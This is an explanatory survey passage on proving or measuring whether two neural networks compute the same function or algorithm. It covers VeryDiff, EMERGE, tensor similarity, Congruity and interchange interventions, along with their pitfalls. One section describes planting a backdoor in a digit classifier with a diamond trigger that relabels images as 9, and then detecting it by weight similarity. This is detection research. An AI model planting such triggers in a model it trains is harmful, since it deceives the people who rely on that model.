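Suppose one network computes max(0, x) and the other max(0, 0.99x), for x between −1 and 1. A tool that bounds each output separately finds the ranges 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.99, so it can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 1. VeryDiff also bounds the difference at every layer. Here the inputs to the two neurons differ by at most 0.01, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01. This proves the bound for every x in the region. If a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the region and try again on the smaller parts.

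On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, VeryDiff's median speed was more than 300 times that of a leading general-purpose verifier. But tracking the difference between the two networks didn't help with top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker requirement that accounts for the network's confidence.

The method needs networks of equal depth and works best when their weights are similar. It subtracts each neuron from the one in the same position, so a copy with shuffled neurons would show large differences until its neurons were matched to the originals. The results of Ito and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks would still differ greatly after matching.

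At the other extreme are two programs that run the same trained model. The software libraries Transformers and vLLM both run GPT-2, but they use different operations and store some weight matrices in transposed form, so their computational graphs differ. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, describe a tool called EMERGE that tries to show that two such graphs compute the same function:

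1. It pairs inputs and weights that have the same values, after transposing or reshaping them if necessary.
2. It works forward through the graphs. Two nodes that apply the same operation to equal inputs must have equal outputs.
3. Where the operations differ but the values agree, it proposes a general rule for replacing one with the other.
4. It tries to prove the rule with a logic solver. If the operation is too opaque for the solver, as vLLM's combined attention operation is, it tests the rule on random inputs.

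EMERGE found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones that developers later confirmed. Its verdict of "equivalent" is a proof only if the solver proved every rule. Otherwise, the verdict rests partly on random testing. Two separately trained models would fail at the first step because they share no weights.

Verifiers can also check a circuit against the model it came from, as Hadad and colleagues do for vision models. Their proofs can cover a continuous range of values patched into the rest of the network, so the result doesn't depend on which corrupted images the researcher chose.

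### Tensor similarity

ReLU networks are hard to compare because they apply a different linear formula in each region of the input space. A polynomial has one formula everywhere, and two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients are. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use this fact to compare networks built from bilinear layers, which compute polynomials.

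A hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. The layer's output is a weighted sum of these products:

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where the rows of L and R hold the weights of the two sums, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and D holds the outgoing weights. (The full version adds a constant 1 to the inputs, which allows for biases.) Tensor similarity takes three steps for a layer with one output:

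1. Make a table of coefficients. The entry in row j and column k adds up, over all hidden units h, the product D_h · L_hj · R_hk. It is the coefficient of x_j·x_k.
2. Symmetrise the table by replacing entries (j, k) and (k, j) with their average. This leaves the function unchanged because x_j·x_k and x_k·x_j are equal.
3. Multiply the two networks' tables entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the length of each table (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The score lies between −1 and 1.

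Here are three small networks with inputs x₁ and x₂:

| Network | Hidden units and outgoing weights | Function | Table before step 2 | Table after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | x₁ · x₂, weight 4 | 4x₁x₂ | (0, 4), (0, 0) | (0, 2), (2, 0) |
| Two squares | (x₁ + x₂)², weight 1; (x₁ − x₂)², weight −1 | 4x₁x₂ | (0, 2), (2, 0) | (0, 2), (2, 0) |
| One square | (x₁ + x₂)², weight 1 | x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) |

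The product network and the two-square network compute the same function with different numbers of units. After symmetrising, their tables are identical. The products of their matching entries add up to 8 and each table has length √8, so the similarity is 8/8 = 1. Without step 2, it would be 8/(4√8), or about 0.71, even though the two functions are equal. The one-square network computes a different function, and its similarity to either of the others is 4/(√8 · 2), also about 0.71.

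The central theorem is that the score equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. This is because each polynomial has only one symmetrised table, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two tables, which is 1 only if they point in the same direction. For example, 4x₁x₂ and 8x₁x₂ score 1. Positive multiples rank a network's possible answers in the same order, but softmax turns them into different probabilities. Proving that two functions are equal therefore also requires checking that their tables have the same norm.

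For a single bilinear layer, the symmetrised table is a complete invariant of the function, so comparing two tables proves or refutes equivalence. The comparison doesn't show how either network works. The product network multiplies its inputs directly, while the two-square network subtracts one square from another, yet they score 1, just as two identical copies would.

In their experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues weight the coefficients differently, so that the score measures how well the outputs agree on average over normally distributed inputs. They calculate this average exactly from the weights. With this weighting, the product and one-square networks score 0.58. For a single layer, a score of 1 still means that the functions are positive multiples of each other.

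The theorem is weaker for deeper networks, where a similarity score of 1 still proves that the functions are proportional, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so the full table soon becomes too large to write down. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore work through the layers one at a time, symmetrising each separately, which can fail to recognise equal functions. For example, one network might compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in its second. Both output x₁²x₂², but their first layers have no coefficients in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0.

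### Finding a hidden backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a change that ordinary testing would miss. They trained a network with one bilinear layer to read digits from photographs of house numbers, then trained it further to add a backdoor. They added a small black diamond to the corner of 10 per cent of the new training images and changed the labels of those images to 9. The network then answered 9 for 96 per cent of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images remained at 81 per cent.

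They tested whether a similarity measure detected the change by comparing saved copies of the network from before and after the backdoor. The separation score is the average similarity between copies from the same phase minus the average between copies from different phases.

| Similarity measure | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
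| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but it requires already knowing what the trigger looks like. Tensor similarity needs no images and shows which digit the attack targets. However, all the copies come from a single network as it trained, so their neurons stay in roughly the same order. This favours comparing raw weights, which would do much worse on separately trained networks.

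One further experiment did compare networks trained from different random seeds. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues subtracted one network's coefficients before it learned the digit 9 from its coefficients afterwards, then compared the difference with a second network. The similarity fell when the second network forgot the digit and rose when it learned it again.

Tensor similarity averages over normally distributed inputs, some of which may never occur in the task, so two networks can have a low score even if their outputs match on every input that does occur. On a toy task, tensor similarity correlated with the similarity of actual outputs at above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions, but the correlation fell to 0.61 when one input was always −10.

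The greater limitation is that the measure requires polynomial models, and standard transformers aren't polynomials because softmax, ReLU and GELU aren't. It therefore can't compare GPT-2 with Pythia. Bilinear transformers avoid this problem by replacing softmax attention with the product of two linear attention patterns. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one with two layers and about 2.9 million parameters, and they cite evidence that such models perform comparably to standard ones.

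### Interpretive equivalence and Congruity

Sun and Toneva compare standard transformers, and they ask about the algorithm instead of the function. They call the networks that carry out an algorithm its implementations, and count two algorithms as equivalent if they have the same implementations. Listing every implementation is impossible, so their method, Congruity, samples a few:

1. Find parts of each model that don't affect the task, and change some of them to make a variant. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
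2. Run both models and their variants on the same inputs, and record their internal activations.
3. Measure the distance between two models by how badly a linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's, in both directions.
4. Score one point if the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model. Score another if the second model is at least as close to its own variant as to the first.
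5. Repeat with new variants and calculate s, the average number of points per round. Congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two models are interchangeable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s and Congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, s is 2 and Congruity is 0.

Two models can also score high when they are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first model is at distance 1 from its variants, the second is at distance 3 from its own, and the two models are 2 apart. The first comparison then always scores a point and the second never does. Together they give a Congruity of 1, even though the first model is always closer to its own variants than to the second model. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal this.

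The first test used the six hand-written procedures for checking lists of numbers, with a hundred variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure and lower between models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The score therefore reflected both how closely related the algorithms were and whether they were identical.

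This is good evidence that Congruity can separate different algorithms, but weaker evidence that it recognises the same algorithm in unrelated networks, because the variants of each procedure all derive from one hand-written original. A stronger test would use transformers that different people wrote independently for the same procedure.

Sun and Toneva then studied how models pick the right name in a sentence, a task for which earlier analyses had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. They made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so size alone didn't lower the score.

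The result agrees with the earlier analyses, but models in one family also share their architecture and much of their training, so any method that recognises families would produce the same pattern. There were also exceptions to the pattern. Pythia-160M had a raised score with GPT-2 Medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why. A more informative test would compare two models from one family that use different circuits for the same task.

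Scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable. Within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next token had a Congruity of 0.48, slightly above the average among the sorting procedures. The standard for counting two algorithms as the same also depends on the changes made in step 1, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. If the researcher makes only small changes, the variants stay close to the original and the standard is strict.

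### What the bounds on interpretive equivalence allow

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds on how different two algorithms can be. Let D be the distance between their sets of implementations, meaning the farthest that any member of one set lies from the nearest member of the other. Let d be the distance between the two models' activations. Under some conditions on how circuits relate to activations,

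(d − s) / (C + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + s + κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω.

The other symbols are slack terms, which make the bounds looser (s is no longer the average score):

- s adds up the largest difference between the models' outputs and, for each model, the error in using a linear map to predict the output from a layer's activations or the reverse.
- C measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations.
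- κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm.
- ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations.

Suppose d is 0.5, s is 0.2, C is 1, κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0.4, and ω is 0.05. The lower bound is 0.3/2 = 0.15 and the upper bound is 1.6. The algorithms differ by at least 0.15, so they are not equivalent. If d were 0, the lower bound would be negative and therefore useless, and the upper bound would still be 1.1. Even perfectly matching activations can't prove equivalence when implementations of the same algorithm differ widely from one another.

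To apply the upper bound to a real model, we would need κ₁ and κ₂, which we can't find without knowing the two most distant implementations of an algorithm that nobody has written down. The theorems explain why similar activations are relevant to the question. The scores for GPT-2 and Pythia are statistical evidence because Sun and Toneva calculated them from samples of variants and sentences.

### Swapping intermediate values

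Another way to compare two networks is to write down an algorithm and test whether each network follows it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) gives the example of an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits, carries 1 if their total is more than 9, then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but insert the carry from 18 + 11, it gives 81.

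An interchange intervention does the same to the network. The researcher runs the network on 18 + 11, records the value at the place that supposedly holds the carry, and inserts it at the same place during a run on 27 + 64. If the network now answers 81, this pair of inputs passes. The share of pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

An interchange intervention resembles activation patching, but it tests a prediction of exactly what the new output will be, whereas patching shows only that a part of the network matters to the output. If every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

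If two networks both pass the test for the same algorithm, they share it at the algorithm's level of description. Each network has its own mapping to the algorithm's variables, so the researcher doesn't have to match their nodes to each other, and the networks can differ in size and wiring. The test can also distinguish networks that produce the same outputs, because it depends on their intermediate values.

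A perfect score on every possible pair of inputs would prove the match for the chosen mapping and set of interventions. Researchers normally test a random sample, which gives only statistical evidence. If they test 1,000 pairs and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent, but it may not be zero.

A network doesn't have to store the carry in a single neuron, so distributed alignment search, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes, looks for it in any direction of the activation space. It rotates the activations from both runs, swaps a few rotated coordinates, rotates back and lets the network continue. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The search learns a rotation for each network, so it works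 even though separately trained networks use different coordinates.

### When the mapping does the work

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways. It is tempting to allow more flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if the mapping can be any invertible function, because every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

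- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all strings of text can.
- Every layer's activations still determine the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If the activations determine the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input, calculate the carry and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, it can translate the result into activations that make the network give the predicted answer. The test would then pass even if the network never calculates a carry, because the mapping would be doing the addition.

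The theorem guarantees only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues checked whether training could find one. They used Pythia models and a simple algorithm for the name task, with one variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random weights reached 100 per cent on held-out examples. For Pythia-410M, an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear mappings were almost perfect only once the model had finished training.

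The choice of mapping also changed where a variable seemed to be. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear mappings found the results of the two comparisons in the early layers but mostly not in the third, while non-linear mappings found them almost perfectly in all three.

*Parasite Features*, published in November 2026, shows that linear mappings are not safe either. Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman), but no later part of the model uses it. A second coordinate controls the verb, which is singular when the coordinate is below 0 and plural when it is above 0. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb.

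We now rotate by 45 degrees and swap the value along the diagonal, which is proportional to the sum of the two coordinates. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, so giving the man the woman's value adds 1 to each of his coordinates. The result is (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses it for that.

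Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear mapping can always create one if some direction separates the inputs, some direction controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. Rotations can also create one, under stricter conditions.

They also found a likely case in a real model. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, but rotations had failed to locate a carry in it. When Sutter and colleagues allowed a further linear change to just two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps began to work. But removing those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model seems to make little use of the first two dimensions when it adds, though language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

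The geometry of the activations gives another warning sign. When the model uses a feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, each group of inputs already lies in the region that produces its output. In the parasitic cases, both groups lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three partial remedies for contrived mappings: assigning each part of the network to at most one variable, penalising mappings that ignore a causal influence, and swapping several variables at once. When comparing two networks, researchers should also choose the type of mapping in advance and run the same search on untrained copies of both. The untrained Pythia models would have passed with the non-linear mapping, so a pass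 by two trained models with that mapping is not evidence that they share an algorithm.
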